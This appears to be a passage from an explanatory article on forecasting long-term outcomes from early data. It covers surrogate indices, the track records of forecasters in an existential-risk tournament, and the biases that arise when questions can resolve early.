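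This calculation relies on two assumptions besides a fair experiment. The first, surrogacy, is that among people with the same early outcomes and background, receiving the program makes no further difference to the long-term outcome. It fails if smaller classes also improve social skills that the tests miss. The second, comparability, is that early and long-term outcomes have the same relationship in the older records as in the experiment. The two data sets can't be used to test surrogacy, because neither records both who received the program and the long-term outcome. But Athey and colleagues show that if the program makes a further difference of at most c, and comparability holds, the estimate is off by at most c.

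They tested the method on GAIN, a job-training program that California started in the 1980s for people on welfare. In Riverside, an experiment assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The researchers then tried to estimate this effect from early data, without using Riverside's long-term results. They estimated the index from 13,725 people in three other parts of California. The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points.

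| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points for the nine-year average effect, almost twice the true figure, because the benefit later faded. The index gave 6.1 points, which was close to the true figure partly because the nine-year average includes those first six quarters.

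With one quarter of data, the index gave only 1.1 points. Its standard error was 0.3, so someone who looked only at random error would have been confident in a badly wrong answer. The estimate rose with each of the next five quarters of data, a sign that the early data had missed something. The researchers could see that six quarters were enough only because they already knew the nine-year result. For programs without such results, they propose a library of indices that have worked in earlier studies.

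Technology companies use similar methods over shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined changes to Netflix's recommendation algorithms and found that an index based on two weeks of data led to the same decision as two months of data about 95% of the time. Netflix would have adopted 79% of the changes that the index recommended if it had waited for the two-month data, but the index recommended only 65% of the changes that Netflix would have adopted then. The 95% figure may be higher partly because companies reject most changes, and two methods that both reject most changes will usually agree.

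*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, describes the even simpler approach of multiplying the early effect by a fixed conversion factor. In Riverside, the right factor would have been about 1.3 after one quarter and 6.4/11.7, or about 0.55, after six quarters, so a factor that works at one time can be badly wrong at another.

The main worry in forecasting fusion from older energy technologies would be whether they are comparable. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that assuming comparability requires one common relationship across data that may vary greatly, and fusion has few close precedents.

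Surrogacy matters a great deal to a government that wants to bring S about, but less to a forecaster who only observes whether S happens, because S can be a good predictor without being a cause. If companies built most earlier plants because they expected to make money, a plant built only because of a subsidy is weaker evidence of widespread use in 2050. Applying the relationship seen in the earlier plants would overstate what the subsidy achieved.

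### Track records and long-run risk

Early outcomes can also help us judge the forecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered a chance to test whether this would settle a long-run disagreement. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely changed either group's views.

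By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on them. The organizers' summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, also compares individuals' short-run accuracy with their forecasts of various long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

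So giving more weight to the participants with the best records would not have moved the group's risk estimates clearly up or down. But this result doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasting, because nobody knows yet which long-run forecasts are accurate, and skilled forecasters can disagree about them.

The test could also have missed a moderate relationship. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and 38 questions measure skill imperfectly. If measured accuracy correlated at 0.5 with real skill, a correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk forecasts would show up as only about 0.15.

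Questions with a common cause make accuracy an even noisier measure of skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hidden coin toss determines whether every event in a contest has a probability of 2/3 or 1/3. A forecaster who doesn't know the result of the toss should give each event 0.5. But over a long contest, someone who happens to guess the toss correctly and gives every event the matching probability will almost certainly score better.

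The type of question matters too. Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did better than individual forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Forecasters who expect little change score well on such questions, but that expectation may be a poor guide to unprecedented events by 2100.

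The answers to particular questions can be more revealing than overall accuracy. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of doing so by then, and specialists had given it 8.6%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on this question should afterwards have given the specialists' view a weight of 0.086/(0.086 + 0.023), or about 0.79. Results on three other AI benchmarks also favored the specialists, but results this closely related can't count as separate tests. But both groups expected too much progress in hydrogen production and carbon capture.

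Even the AI results have little bearing on extinction unless faster AI progress makes extinction more likely. Judging whether it does requires conditional forecasts about AI, which a general accuracy score doesn't test. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### Questions that can resolve early in only one way

An informative early question can still mislead if its answer affects when we learn it. "Will this happen by 2040?" can resolve early only as yes, like the earlier question about a fusion plant by the end of 2050. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a visitor from 2035 asking whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes. Other questions can resolve early only as no. In 2025, a researcher could include the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" in a set of resolved questions only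 because she had died before 2026, when she would have turned 100.

Such questions are common enough to affect results. In one published collection, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, so a forecaster who knew the collection date could deduce the answers. In another, the share was at least 10%.

Suppose researchers ask 2,000 questions about whether various events will happen. Each event has a 5% chance of happening each year until it happens. Half the questions have two-year deadlines and half have ten-year deadlines. After two years, the researchers train a model on all the questions that have resolved.

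| Deadline | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Yes among resolved questions | Yes at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | about 98 | about 902 | 10% | 10% |
| Ten years | about 98 | 0 | 100% | 40% |

A model that uses deadlines would learn to predict yes on every ten-year question, although only 40% of them will eventually resolve yes. If it didn't use deadlines, it would learn the overall rate of about 18%, which is too high for the short questions and too low for the long ones. Adding more questions of the same kinds wouldn't correct either error.

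Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the evaluation date. In the example, that means discarding all the ten-year questions, including those already answered. Researchers could instead break each one into questions with fixed, shorter deadlines, such as whether the event will happen within two years. Either method gives an unbiased sample, but only of short-term questions, and skill at those may not carry over to longer-term ones.

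Statisticians call data of this kind censored. They have another solution, which is to keep the unfinished cases and record how long each has gone without the event. In the example, 1,000 ten-year questions were open at the start of the first year and 950 at the start of the second, which makes 1,950 question-years. About 97.5 events happened, a rate of 5% a year. If that rate stays constant, 40% of the questions (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will resolve yes by their deadlines, which is correct.

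The last step depends on an assumption that forecasters can't test with the data. If the annual chance rose to 10% after the second year, about 61% of the questions would resolve yes, but the results from the first two years would be the same. Censoring methods use the open questions to learn about the past, but forecasters still have to judge whether the pattern will continue.

Writing questions after the event can also introduce bias. News reports more often cover things that happened than things that didn't, so questions based on them tend to give away their answers. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one such collection, without giving it any news, and it answered up to 80% of the four-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Conversely, if a company closes in early 2025, few people will write a question about its revenue that autumn,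 even though the answer is zero.

Selective resolution can also distort the estimated link between S and L. Suppose a forecaster studies 20 older energy technologies that each had an early commercial plant. Six went on to supply a tenth of some country's electricity, four were abandoned, and ten are still in development. Dropping the unfinished cases gives 6/10, the 0.6 in the fusion example. But the right figure could be anywhere from 6/20 (0.3), if none of the ten succeeds, to 16/20 (0.8), if all of them do. With the other two numbers unchanged, S could remove anywhere from about 6% to 48% of L's variance.
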